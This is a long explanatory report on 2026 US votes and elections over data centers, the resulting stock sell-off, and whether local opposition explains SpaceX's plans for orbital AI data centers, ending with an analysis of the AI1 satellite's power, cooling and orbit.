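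The binding measures' effect on planned capacity is harder to estimate, because the tallies count measures rather than megawatts. Some affect no planned capacity. Granville's organizers called their cap largely symbolic because nobody had proposed a data center in the village. Others may not apply to the project that prompted them. Piqua had signed development and utility agreements with Meta before the vote, and AIStockWire reports that it is unclear whether the cap applies to Meta's project. Sunbury's cap has left Amazon's planned $2 billion data center in doubt while city officials study the legal consequences, according to The Columbus Focal's *Sunbury Voters' Data Center Ban Leaves Amazon Project in Limbo* (2026).

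The Wilmington and Sunbury projects total $8 billion, about an eighth of what Data Center Watch recorded as blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026. The full figure is higher because this sum leaves out the Vantage, Prologis, Meta and EdgeConneX projects. But some of these projects will survive in court, and others can move a few miles, since each Ohio cap covers only land inside the city or village limits.

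A statewide cap would close off that second route. Conserve Ohio says it has gathered 130,000 signatures for a constitutional amendment banning data centers above 25 MW, which it hopes to put on the November 2027 ballot. It needs about 410,000, and its first attempt fell short with about 70,000. If passed, the amendment would affect far more capacity than all of Ohio's local votes so far.

### The December votes

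Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, departed from the pattern on 1 December by approving up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center that the company Serverfarm is already building, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026). The city council had authorized the bonds in July through two ordinances, one allowing up to $50 billion for equipment and improvements and the other up to $5 billion for land. Both provided for payments to the city in place of taxes. Opponents gathered 425 signatures against each ordinance.

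Opponents in Clarksville forced a vote and lost it. But the question was more favorable to the developer than a proposed ban would have been, because it concerned the financing and not whether the data center could be built, as McCauley (2026) explains in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. Construction had also begun months earlier. With the two Clarksville measures added to McCauley's count for the year through mid-November, voters favored limits in 46 of 49 measures.

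Two more places scheduled votes for later in December. Hollis, Maine, set 8 December for a vote on a 180-day moratorium covering data centers of 2,500 square feet or more, about the floor area of a large house. The town's select board had lowered the threshold from 25,000 square feet the day after the November election. Mandan, North Dakota, votes on 15 December on banning data centers that would draw 25 MW or more. More than 700 residents signed the petition for that vote, according to Bismarck Source's *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban* (2026). They want to stop a $3.4 billion project by the developer Stark Power. Construction has not started and the project still needs the city's approval, so a ban could stop it before the developer has permits to defend in court.

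## The state races and the market reaction

Developers can get around a town's ban by building in the next town, but a state government can hold up projects everywhere within its borders. Barkin and colleagues expect 13 states to add 43.5 GW in 2028, or 70% of the national total. Ten of those states elected governors on 3 November. Nine of the 20 nominees in those races wanted a pause on new construction, and the other 11 wanted developers to meet new conditions. Both positions had supporters in both parties.

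### Texas

Texas has about a quarter of the AI capacity planned in the United States, and only Virginia has more data centers in operation (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). A tax break helped attract them. In 2015 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, signed a law exempting large data centers from sales tax on eligible purchases for 20 years (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). In November 2025, at an event with Google, he still called Texas the "epicenter of AI development". Then rural residents began to object to projects near them. On 30 June 2026, Abbott said the state should end the tax break and keep AI data centers out of rural neighborhoods. He ordered the audit of grid connections in August and the freeze on environmental permits in September.

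Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who unseated him, went further, calling in July for a moratorium on new data centers until the legislature could pass statewide rules. She later told a television station that the moratorium would cover "any new permits". She also wanted a special session to repeal the tax exemption, and burned a copy of the law in a campaign video.

The laws she proposes would make developers hire licensed union labor, give up nondisclosure agreements and prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water. They would also end subsidies, void any water contract that threatens a community's supply, and give residents a say in whether and where developers build. A developer with enough money could meet most of these conditions, but the moratorium could stop a project outright.

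Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027. From that day she can withdraw or replace Abbott's directives and choose the chairs of the utility and environmental commissions. She can also nominate commissioners as seats open, though the Senate must confirm them. She could therefore order a new permit freeze much like Abbott's.

Abbott's freeze did not stop all permitting. Two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after his order, according to Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*. Some construction permits had gone through the environmental commission's automated filing system. The commission then suspended 17 construction approvals and made applicants file on paper. Another difficulty for Hinojosa is that the commissioners will at first be Abbott's appointees.

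Most of her program needs the legislature, which convenes on 12 January. Only lawmakers can repeal the tax exemption or write her rules on labor, household bills and water into law. Republicans held both chambers going into the election, so she will need Republican votes in any chamber where they keep a majority. She already has some for repealing the exemption. Mesa reports that 23 of the 31 state senators back a repeal bill, including Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the Senate Finance Committee.

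Bills that pass in the spring generally take effect on 1 September. An earlier date requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The repeal might get that in the Senate, but the rest of her program probably would not. One Republican lawmaker, Brian Harrison, wants to reduce the governor's emergency powers before she takes office, according to CadNews' *Hinojosa vows to protect Texas citizens from data centers*. That would require a special session, which only Abbott could call before 19 January.

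Abbott has ended his permit freeze, so Hinojosa won't inherit it. On 13 November, ten days after Abbott lost the election, his office told the environmental commission that the state's grid operator had finished gathering information. By 16 November the commission was processing permits normally again. Hinojosa had called the freeze "a scam" during the campaign and predicted that Abbott would lift it right after the election. The grid operator had answers from 433 of the 465 large power users it was auditing, and did not plan to publish its findings until 10 December.

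Within weeks of Musk's post about space, Texas issued one of its first permits after the freeze for a SpaceX project. The permit covers a gas-fired power plant of about 750 MW for the company's proposed $24 billion data center at Starbase, its launch site in South Texas, according to a Politico report that Mesa cites.

Developers have about nine weeks between the end of Abbott's freeze and Hinojosa's inauguration, which mainly helps those whose applications are nearly ready. If she then stops permits until the regular session ends on 31 May, the new freeze will last a little over four months. If she keeps it in place until new laws take effect in September, it will last more than seven. Before the election, Barkin and colleagues had warned of a single freeze lasting close to a year. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen thought Abbott's "lame-duck-permitting push" would lead Democrats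 to demand a firmer stand from Hinojosa, making an early deal with developers less likely.

Hinojosa has sounded more conciliatory since winning. "It is not that I hate data centers," she told CNN, adding that she hated the way they were taking advantage of Texas. She told a Houston station that the state had always been pro-business, but that development now had to be a partnership that benefits Texans. On Fox News, she said she looked forward to working with Musk on the same condition. She hasn't withdrawn the moratorium, but these remarks leave room for a deal in which developers accept her terms and the state keeps issuing permits.

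### Ohio and the other states

In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown portrayed Senator Jon Husted as the "face of data centers" and defeated him, returning to the Senate two years after losing his seat. Brown led by 48.5% to 46.6% with 88% of the estimated vote counted, according to Stevenson (2026), in *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats' Senate chances*. Trump had carried the state by 11.2 points in 2024. Brown's win doesn't directly affect data center construction in Ohio, since a US senator has no vote on the state's zoning or permits.

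The governor has more influence over those. Amy Acton, also a Democrat, won the Ohio governor's race. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) lists Ohio among the states, with Texas and Georgia, where Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers ended long Republican control of the governor's office. But according to Barkin and colleagues, both parties' candidates in Ohio supported a pause. A voter who wanted one could have chosen either, so Acton's win is weak evidence that the issue changed many votes.

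In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms won the governorship after campaigning for a statewide pause. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews defeated Republican Senator Darline Graham with advertisements about "Data Center Darline". The advertisements accused Graham of caring more about the president's data center than about living costs, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, won another term after growing more skeptical of data centers as the election approached, though Abbott lost after a similar shift.

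None of the 20 nominees that Barkin and colleagues tracked campaigned on keeping the existing rules, so no winner in those races simply favored data centers. Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), and on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. At the time of Newsweek's count, 15 House Republicans had lost, a small part of the party's membership, so many members who favor data centers must have kept their seats.

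Newsweek emphasizes that 13 of those 15 losers had booster ratings, but the party's average suggests that such ratings were also common among the Republicans who won. The figure would be strong evidence if far fewer of the winners had them. The ratings also cover AI policy in general, including safety and jobs. Republicans in competitive districts would have been at risk in a bad year for their party whatever they thought of data centers.

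### How far data centers decided the races

The best evidence that data centers mattered is a national exit poll. Mesa reports that 56% of voters in NBC's poll called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found them to be a major factor for over half of voters. The two findings are not independent, because the main television networks and the Associated Press all planned to use the same survey in 2026, the Voter Poll by the research firm SSRS, according to the encyclopedia article *2026 United States elections*.

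The exit poll can also include people who vote early or by mail, not only those questioned as they leave polling places. SSRS ran the 2025 version from 22 October through election day on 4 November.

Other polls suggest that data centers hardly mattered to voters. In an October NBC News poll, only 3% of voters named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI drove 1% of votes, the lowest share of any option it offered. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, described the result in a webinar covered in Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

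These results are compatible because the questions differ. A voter can call prices, the president and data centers all major factors, but can pick only one top issue. Data centers can also be a major factor for someone who always votes for Democrats without changing that person's vote.

In the CBS results, most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area, yet they voted predominantly for Republican candidates. In an August poll of 1,200 registered Texas voters, 57% opposed a data center in their community and 30% supported one, but Abbott still led Hinojosa.

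The poll most favorable to Democrats comes from Climate Power, an advocacy group. It said that an exit poll by Hart Research gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in contested areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The advantage measures which party voters preferred on the issue, not how many chose a candidate because of it.

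Reason, however, reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. The magazine suggests that Democrats had trouble standing out on the issue because Republicans had also turned against data centers. Democrats may also have run more of these advertisements in difficult races, in which case the comparison would be weak evidence of whether the advertisements worked.

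Other factors mattered more than data centers. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Stevenson before the election that the biggest factor in Ohio was Trump's collapsing popularity and that economic concerns had made the state competitive. Zuckerman and Tobias (2026), in *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio's 2026 U.S. Senate election*, credit Brown's win to his emphasis on affordability. The blog Outside the Beltway is wary of explaining an election by any single issue except the cost of living or a major war, and voters in 2026 faced both high prices and the war with Iran. It still thought data centers mattered "at least at the margins".

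The cost of living and data centers are hard to separate as issues, because a voter who told a pollster that prices were their top concern may have been thinking of a utility bill.

Brown's lead of 1.9 points would have disappeared if about one voter in a hundred had switched from him to Husted. Data centers could have changed that many votes even if Cygnal's 1% is right, but so could several other issues. Data centers probably didn't cause the national Democratic victory, which extended to places with no data center dispute and followed a steep fall in the president's popularity. They much more clearly affected what the winners promised, since candidates in both parties adopted stricter positions before anyone voted.

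### The fall in share prices

On Thursday 5 November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5% to close at 24,315, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Shares in some companies that depend on new data centers were falling faster that morning. Tiarsmith reported that at 11:25 AM Eastern time, Nebius was down 13.9% at $121.79, CoreWeave 9.9% at $43.65 and SpaceX 7.4% at $125.86. These prices are from about two hours into trading, so they aren't directly comparable with the index's fall at the close.

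Nebius and CoreWeave rent out AI computing and need new capacity to grow, so tighter rules could hurt them. Amazon and Microsoft shares rallied, according to Tiarsmith. Both companies have other large businesses and already run many data centers, which could become more valuable if competitors struggle to build. That would explain the difference, but so would investors moving money from risky companies to safer ones.

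Bickerton reports that Morgan Stanley named the developers MARA Holdings, Cipher Digital, SEI and Galaxy Digital as the most exposed in Texas, and thought power companies such as Vistra and NRG Energy could also be vulnerable. Baird, another investment firm, said a moratorium could hurt Oracle and CoreWeave.

The election was only one reason for the sell-off. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors also worried about how companies would finance AI and whether the spending would pay off. The decline had also begun earlier. The Nasdaq was already about 7% below its October record at the close on 4 November, and it closed about 12% below the record the next day. Tiarsmith's article adds that one of the three falling stocks had no clear link to the vote.

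The fall in SpaceX's shares doesn't support the idea that the election was good news for orbital data centers, since the shares might have risen or at least held up if investors had thought so. But SpaceX also has data centers on the ground, and the market was falling, so the drop doesn't show what investors thought of its plans for space.

### What Goldman Sachs's 45% means

The investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that states likely to tighten their data center rules hold 45% of planned US capacity, according to Tiarsmith. Texas has nearly 25%, so the other states on the bank's list have about 20% combined. The estimate depends on which states the bank expects to act and which announced projects it counts as planned.

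The 45% is the share of capacity in places where the rules may change, which is much larger than the share developers are likely to lose. They would lose all of it only if every state on the list acted, the new rules stopped every project there, and no developer could comply or move to another state. That is unlikely, since most of Hinojosa's own proposals would let a developer build after meeting certain conditions.

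Before the election, Barkin and colleagues made a similar estimate for capacity due in 2028. If a candidate proposing a pause won in every state where one was running, those states would contain roughly 30 GW, or 48% of the group's national forecast. If the less restrictive candidates won, the figure would be 5.7 GW, mostly in Ohio and Oregon, where both parties' candidates wanted a pause. Texas accounts for about 18 GW, so Hinojosa's win alone raised the total from 5.7 GW to around 24 GW. How much of that capacity is delayed depends on the permits each project still needs and on how long any pause lasts.

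Goldman Sachs still expected rapid building. Three weeks after the election, it said another 52 GW of data center capacity could come online in 2028, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026).

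## Whether local opposition is Musk's reason

Musk had argued for orbital data centers for at least nine months before he posted about them on election night, mostly for reasons to do with electricity. The closest he came to mentioning local opposition was a line in February about the hardship that data centers impose on communities.

### The reasons Musk and SpaceX have given

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026 and posted a memo about the merger signed by Musk. He wrote that AI depends on large data centers on the ground, which need immense amounts of power and cooling. In a passage that Scientific American quotes, he argued that the world could not meet AI's demand for electricity in this way "without imposing hardship on communities and the environment". A longer extract in SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI* includes his claim that in the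 long term "space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale".

Opponents of data centers would agree with what Musk wrote about hardship. But he was writing about harm to communities, which is different from opposition by them. Residents may be unable to stop a harmful project, or may stop one that would have done little harm. His "pitchfork" line in November was about residents' anger.

The fullest version of the argument is in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, shortly before the company's stock market listing. SpaceX argued that the electricity supply is growing too slowly for AI. US generation grew by 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023, and by less than 3% a year from 2023 to 2025. The company put US demand for computing at 62 GW in 2025 and the power supply at 49 GW. The second figure must mean power available to data centers, since American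 power plants generate about 500 GW on average. SpaceX also said that a solar array in orbit can generate more than five times as much energy as one of the same area on the ground, because the sunlight is continuous and no atmosphere weakens it.

SpaceX called the main constraints on AI "physical" and listed chip manufacturing, data center infrastructure and power generation. Its risk factor on expanding its data centers adds the price of power and water, long lead times, scarce materials and changing regulation. Neither passage mentions residents who oppose data centers. A moratorium would count as changing regulation, but the rules SpaceX discusses there concern natural gas and water. The company lists "public and regulatory tolerance" among the challenges facing its Starship rocket, but it means tolerance of failed flights.

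SpaceX also told investors that the case for data centers in orbit could weaken if there were a breakthrough in energy on the ground, such as better nuclear power, or if demand for AI grew more slowly. Either would ease a shortage of power, so the warning is consistent with energy being the main reason for the plan.

On 29 August Musk posted that, by "consensus estimate", about 15 GW of the AI hardware produced in 2027 could not be turned on that year. He didn't name the forecasters. He called the problem "harder than just finding power", because builders also need transformers, wiring, liquid cooling, chillers and complex networking. He meant that builders need both electricity and equipment, though 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle* (2026) summarizes this as a shortage of equipment "rather than electricity".

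Three days later, in a speech to the G20 group of large economies, Musk described the 15 GW as a shortfall of power, according to a summary by xAI's chatbot Grok. Musk reposted the summary, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Musk warns G20 of a 15 gigawatt AI power shortfall by 2027* (2026) reproduces, but it may simplify what he said. For comparison, SemiAnalysis expects companies worldwide to add more than 50 GW of data center capacity in 2027, and an extra 15 GW of idle chips would be very expensive.

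Musk again cited a shortage of power when Ron Baron asked him about orbit on 6 November. Rogers reports him saying that adding 200 GW a year or more would require going to orbit because "there just isn't enough power on the ground". Running 200 GW for a year takes about 1,750 terawatt-hours, roughly two-fifths of all the electricity the United States generates. Adding that much supply every year would be extremely hard, so the claim is plausible at that scale. But 200 GW is more than three times what SemiAnalysis forecasts the US will add in 2028, so Musk was talking about a later stage of the boom, not the projects that towns are voting on now.

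### Power, equipment and permission

Musk says that there isn't enough power and that builders can't install equipment fast enough. The claim that communities refuse data centers is a separate one, and each of these three problems has a different remedy on Earth.

| Claim | Where Musk or SpaceX made it | What would help on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| There is not enough power | February memo, June filing, G20 speech, Baron interview | More power plants and transmission lines |
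| Builders can't install equipment fast enough | June filing, August post | More factories and skilled workers |
| Communities refuse | The "pitchfork" line, which Musk did not connect to orbit | Better terms for residents, or other sites |

Power shortages and local opposition overlap because power plants and transmission lines need permission too. If residents block a transmission line, a data center many miles away may go without electricity, and its developer will see this as a power shortage. A state that freezes air permits can have the same effect on a project with its own gas turbines. Local opposition may therefore indirectly cause some of the shortage Musk describes, though he hasn't said so.

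Even if every US county started welcoming data centers now, most of the 15 GW would probably still sit idle in 2027, because developers need land and permits well before the chips arrive. By SemiAnalysis's count, most of the US capacity due in 2027 was already under construction before the election. A town vote in November 2026 mostly can't delay those projects, though late transformers can. Musk also gave the 15 GW estimate two months before the election.

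People may also oppose a project that generates its own power. SpaceX plans to generate all the electricity for its new campus in South Texas, but county officials and some residents have objected to the project.

### Memphis and Southaven

SpaceX already runs very large data centers on the ground, and they show how working around the power shortage can create local opposition. The Colossus sites, which SpaceX acquired with xAI, are in and around Memphis, Tennessee, and nearby Southaven, Mississippi. According to SpaceX's filing, the first chips at Colossus, which was built in the shell of an old factory, were running within 122 days, and the first at Colossus II within 91. The company puts the industry benchmark for a new 100 MW data center at about two years.

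By August the sites had a rated power draw of 1.4 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027*. Musk told employees he was aiming for 10 GW by the end of 2027. To reach that, SpaceX would have to add 8.6 GW in less than 17 months, about a quarter of what SemiAnalysis expects all companies to add in its top 20 states in 2027. Musk estimated that each watt would earn $30 to $50 a year, so 10 GW would bring in $300 billion to $500 billion in annual revenue. SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion.

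SpaceX told investors that it relies "significantly" on natural gas and gas turbines to power its data centers. Burning gas on site lets a company avoid waiting years for a large grid connection, but people nearby are exposed to the exhaust. In April the civil rights group NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech. It alleges that they illegally ran 27 turbines without an air permit at the Southaven power plant, according to Gizmodo. The environmental law groups Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center represent the NAACP.

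The main complaint is air pollution. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, and critics say the effects fall disproportionately on nearby communities, many of them Black. According to Particle News, xAI replies that the turbines are temporary "mobile" generators, presumably to argue that the usual permit rules don't apply. Particle News also mentions permits for 15 turbines and recent counts of about 46 on site, but those two numbers may not cover the same location, so the gap is weaker evidence than it looks.

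The complaints in Southaven are a good example of the hardship Musk wrote about in February, and his own company is accused of causing it. SpaceX warned investors that the litigation and permit problems could harm its AI business, Particle News reports, but it didn't leave. Gizmodo reported in May that the company's stock-market filing revealed an investment of nearly $3 billion in gas turbines. The data centers also grew, from about 1 GW at the end of March to 1.4 GW in August, if the company's figure and Tom's Hardware's measure the same thing.

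### SpaceX's building since the election

On 12 November, eight days after Musk's post, SpaceX announced plans to spend more than $74 billion on two ground data centers, according to Dow Jones' *SpaceX Plans More Than $74 Billion in Texas, Arizona Data-Center Investments* (2026). About $24 billion would go to a campus at Starbase in South Texas, and about $50 billion to one in Cochise County, Arizona. These plans suggest that local opposition is not Musk's reason for turning to space, since SpaceX should then be slowing its construction on the ground.

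SpaceX had started work on the Texas site before the election, and said in the announcement that the project had already created more than 3,000 construction jobs. The announcement shows that the vote hadn't discouraged Musk from building data centers on the ground, but because work was already under way, it doesn't show that the vote made him more eager to build them.

The Texas campus also shows how a large company can get around local restrictions without moving its data centers to space. The land, 444 acres near the Port of Brownsville, used to be part of Brownsville. *Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers* (Occhino, 2026) reports that SpaceX asked the city to release the land and offered $220 million for city water and wastewater projects. Brownsville agreed, and the neighboring city of Starbase, which incorporated around SpaceX's launch site in 2025, annexed the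 land. When Brownsville's 90-day moratorium on data centers took effect in early November, it did not apply to the project.

On 17 November, Cameron County commissioners voted 3 to 2 against continuing talks on a tax abatement that would have spared SpaceX's campus all county property tax for ten years. The vote makes the campus more expensive but doesn't prohibit it. Starbase's city commission scheduled a hearing on a separate abatement for 9 December.

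The South Texas Environmental Justice Network announced a protest, arguing that the project would pollute the air, use up water and raise energy bills. SpaceX responds to the concern about bills by promising not to draw on the public grid. The concern about pollution is harder to dismiss, because the state's permit allows 35 gas turbines to emit up to 248 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Other residents want the jobs. Rising home values also benefit owners more than renters, and one Brownsville teacher told the Texas Tribune that her home had tripled in value since SpaceX arrived.

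The Arizona campus is less far along because it needs county approval. At full size it would draw 6 GW, nearly two-thirds of the record peak demand on the system of Arizona Public Service, a utility with about 1.5 million customers. Its power would come through two local electric cooperatives. SpaceX says a nearby coal and gas power station would grow from about 1 GW to more than 6 GW. The application lists $3.6 billion of grid upgrades.

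SpaceX is trying to win over its neighbors in Arizona. It promises dry cooling, about 1,000 permanent jobs and electricity bills up to 20% lower for members of the cooperatives, according to Reuters' *SpaceX plans over $74 billion investment in Texas, Arizona AI campuses* (2026). Arizona's attorney general still asked the county supervisors to delay their vote, and Occhino reports that officials and residents want proof of who will pay for the power. The county's planning commission set its hearing for 9 December, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX's $74 Billion-Plus Computing Plans Face Hearings in Two States* (2026).

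Even with both campuses, Musk would have trouble reaching 10 GW by the end of 2027. The existing 1.4 GW, the 750 MW power plant in Texas and the full 6 GW in Arizona come to about 8.2 GW, and SpaceX is unlikely to finish a 6 GW site that quickly when it doesn't yet have permission to build it. Local opposition could easily make him miss the target, but so could a shortage of turbines or transformers.

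SpaceX's borrowing also suggests that it will rely on data centers on the ground for now. *Elon Musk predicts neocloud shakeout as credit for AI infrastructure dries up* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Musk disclosed in October that the company had borrowed $40 billion to buy chips for its AI data centers. He expects the chips to arrive in the first half of 2027 and guesses that the first Starmind launch will be in the third quarter, so nearly all of those chips will presumably go into data centers on the ground.

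AI brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, according to Reuters, up from 17% in the first quarter, based on figures in the company's filing. Anthropic alone agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at the Colossus sites, though either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. SpaceX would give up a lot of money if it stopped building on the ground before its satellites could replace that capacity.

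Musk has reason to worry about politics. In its November announcement, SpaceX said the Texas project needed a "stable, competitive, and supportive policy environment". Governor-elect Hinojosa has promised to freeze approvals, but Dow Jones reports that Wall Street analysts largely expect her to spare projects that already have permits or have broken ground. The election may therefore have made ground construction more urgent in the short run, since SpaceX had a strong reason to get its Texas permit and keep building before she takes office in January.

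### A joke, a sales pitch or a change of plan

The X post was very probably at least partly a joke, like the post about space lasers that followed it. The "pitchfork" line was also a quip, but it refers to real anger.

In both remarks, Musk was also promoting orbital computing, which SpaceX wants to sell. The company has had public shareholders since June, and by mid-August its market value had fallen nearly $570 billion in less than two months. Investors who believe in orbital computing have a reason to value SpaceX above other AI companies, because it owns the rockets. Anger at ground data centers makes orbital computing easier to sell, whether or not that anger is why SpaceX came up with the idea.

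SpaceX argues that orbital data centers avoid the limits on land, water and grid power that hold back AI on the ground, according to Scientific American. Jonathan McDowell, who keeps a widely used catalog of objects in orbit, doubts the comparison because solar panels, satellite factories and rockets have environmental costs of their own. People who live near a launch site or a satellite factory could also object to those. Moving data centers to orbit would therefore shift some of the hardship in Musk's memo to other places.

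There is little evidence that the election changed Musk's plans. SpaceX had committed to orbital computing by February, and other companies were also pursuing it. The Next Web lists Starcloud as one of them, and SpaceX's filing cites a January article on data centers in space by Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston. Google already had a test chip in orbit when Musk spoke to Baron.

In June 2026 SpaceX expected to start deploying its computing satellites "as early as 2028", but by November Musk was guessing the third quarter of 2027. In the answers Rogers quotes, he didn't attribute the earlier date to the vote. He also said that SpaceX had designed the Starmind computers with Nvidia, which must have begun well before election day.

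Local opposition could still become one of Musk's reasons. If Cochise County turns down the $50 billion campus, SpaceX can offer better terms, look for another county or put the money into satellites. Only the last choice would be good evidence that the refusal had led SpaceX to move computing into orbit.

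## How SpaceX's orbital data centers would work

SpaceX would need thousands of satellites to replace a large campus like the one in Cochise County. Its first design for the Starmind constellation is a satellite called AI1. Musk presented the design in a 30-minute video in June, days before SpaceX's shares began trading, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk Shows Detailed Design of AI Data Center Satellite* (2026).

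SpaceX's *Starmind* lists an average of 120 kW of computing for the craft, a peak of 150 kW, a height of 20 meters and a wingspan of 70 meters (about 230 feet). That is slightly wider than a Boeing 747-8, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft*. Solar panels and radiators make up most of the craft. Musk compared the computing inside to a single Nvidia GB300 rack, a cabinet of 72 AI chips that draws around 140 kW on the ground.

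### One satellite, step by step

The solar panels would produce up to 150 kW, at 250 watts per square meter, according to Quartz (2026). That requires 600 square meters of panel, a bit more than the area of two tennis courts. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,361 watts per square meter, so the panels would need to convert about 18% of it to electricity, which ordinary silicon cells can do.

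The satellite also has to stay out of Earth's shadow. SpaceX plans to fly it about 600 km up in a sun-synchronous orbit, which passes close to the poles. Earth bulges at the equator, and the pull of the bulge turns the plane of this orbit by about one degree a day. Earth moves around the sun at the same rate, so the orbit keeps nearly the same angle to the sun all year. In the "dawn-dusk" version, the satellite follows the line between day and night, with the sun to one side. Google's engineers picked this version for their project, according to Open Magazine's *AI Data Centres in Space* (2026). SpaceX promises continuous solar power, which implies that it has picked the dawn-dusk version too.

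Musk told the Baron conference that the lack of an atmosphere gives "30% more solar power in space", Rogers reports. That is about right for a clear noon, when a panel on the ground receives around 1,000 watts per square meter, but it leaves out night, clouds and low sun, which matter much more. Over a year, a panel in a good location on the ground averages about a quarter of its maximum output, so a panel of the same size in orbit would produce more than five times as much energy, which is the figure SpaceX gave investors. Google says up to eight times, which fits a cloudier site where panels average 17% of their maximum.

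Musk's claim that the satellite needs only a "very tiny" battery is roughly right, though at 600 km a dawn-dusk orbit still crosses Earth's shadow during about three months of the year, for up to 20 minutes of each 97-minute orbit. Running 120 kW of chips for 20 minutes takes 40 kilowatt-hours, about half the battery of a long-range electric car. Such a battery might weigh over 200 kg, on a satellite that weighs only about two tons. SpaceX could instead pause the chips in the shadow and lose roughly 4% of the year's computing. A ground site running on solar power alone would need about 1,700 kilowatt-hours of battery storage to run the same chips through a 14-hour winter night.

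Some stored energy would also be useful in sunlight, because at their peak the chips draw all 150 kW that the panels produce, leaving nothing for the pumps, lasers and thrusters.

The power goes to Nvidia's Rubin AI chips and Vera processors, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克预言AI算力将全部搬上太空* (2026), though SpaceX says the satellite can take computing modules from any supplier. Jewett (2026) reported in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* that on 1 December Nvidia unveiled a version of this hardware that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX. Weight alone would have required a redesign. SpaceX gives the satellite's efficiency as 70 kW per ton, so AI1 would weigh 1.7 tons if the figure refers to average power and 2.1 tons if it refers to peak power. A GB300 rack built for the ground weighs about 1.4 tons without panels or radiators.

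Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip comes out as heat. On the ground, air and water carry the heat away. A satellite in a vacuum can only radiate it as infrared light, following the formula P = εσAT⁴. P is the heat radiated in watts, and ε (emissivity) measures how well the surface radiates, from 0 to 1. A is the radiating area in square meters, T is the temperature in kelvins, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸.

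A radiator at 330 K (57°C) with an emissivity of 0.9 gives off 605 watts per square meter of surface. A flat panel that radiates from both faces gives off twice that, or 1,210 watts per square meter of panel, so shedding 120 kW takes about 99 square meters of panel.

The radiator also absorbs some heat. If SpaceX keeps it edge-on to the sun and upright over Earth, the planet's infrared radiation adds around 110 watts per square meter of panel, which raises the required area to about 109 square meters. Turning one face to the sun would add roughly another 270 watts per square meter, even with a white coating.

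AI1 has up to 110 square meters of radiator, according to Tom's Hardware, so the published design works in theory. At the 150 kW peak, the radiator would have to run at about 73°C. This holds only if 110 square meters is the size of the panel. If SpaceX counted both faces, the panel is half as big and would have to run at well over 100°C, too hot to cool the chips.

AI1 would have to shed more than six times as much heat per square meter as the International Space Station's main cooling system, which sheds about 70 kW from 422 square meters. Part of the gap arises because the station's radiators run much colder, and a surface near freezing radiates only about half as much heat as one at 57°C. Musk has answered doubts about heat by pointing to SpaceX's fleet of more than 10,000 Starlink internet satellites. The fleet is good evidence that the company can mass-produce spacecraft, but each satellite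 handles only a small fraction of AI1's heat.

Finally, AI1 would send the user's answer by laser to a Starlink satellite, which would relay it through other satellites and then down to the ground by radio. A written answer is only a few kilobytes. Light takes about 33 milliseconds to travel 10,000 km, while an AI model often needs several seconds to write a reply, so most chatbot users wouldn't notice the added delay.

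### What AI chips have done in orbit so far

The Nvidia satellite that Musk mentioned to Baron belongs to Starcloud, a startup that raised $250 million in August at a valuation of $2.3 billion (Jewett, 2026, *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*). The satellite launched in November 2025 with one H100, a chip that draws up to 700 watts. The next month, Starcloud used it to train a language model, the first trained in space. The model was NanoGPT, a very small one that people mostly use for teaching, and it was trained on the works of Shakespeare, though 凤凰网 describes it as a large model.

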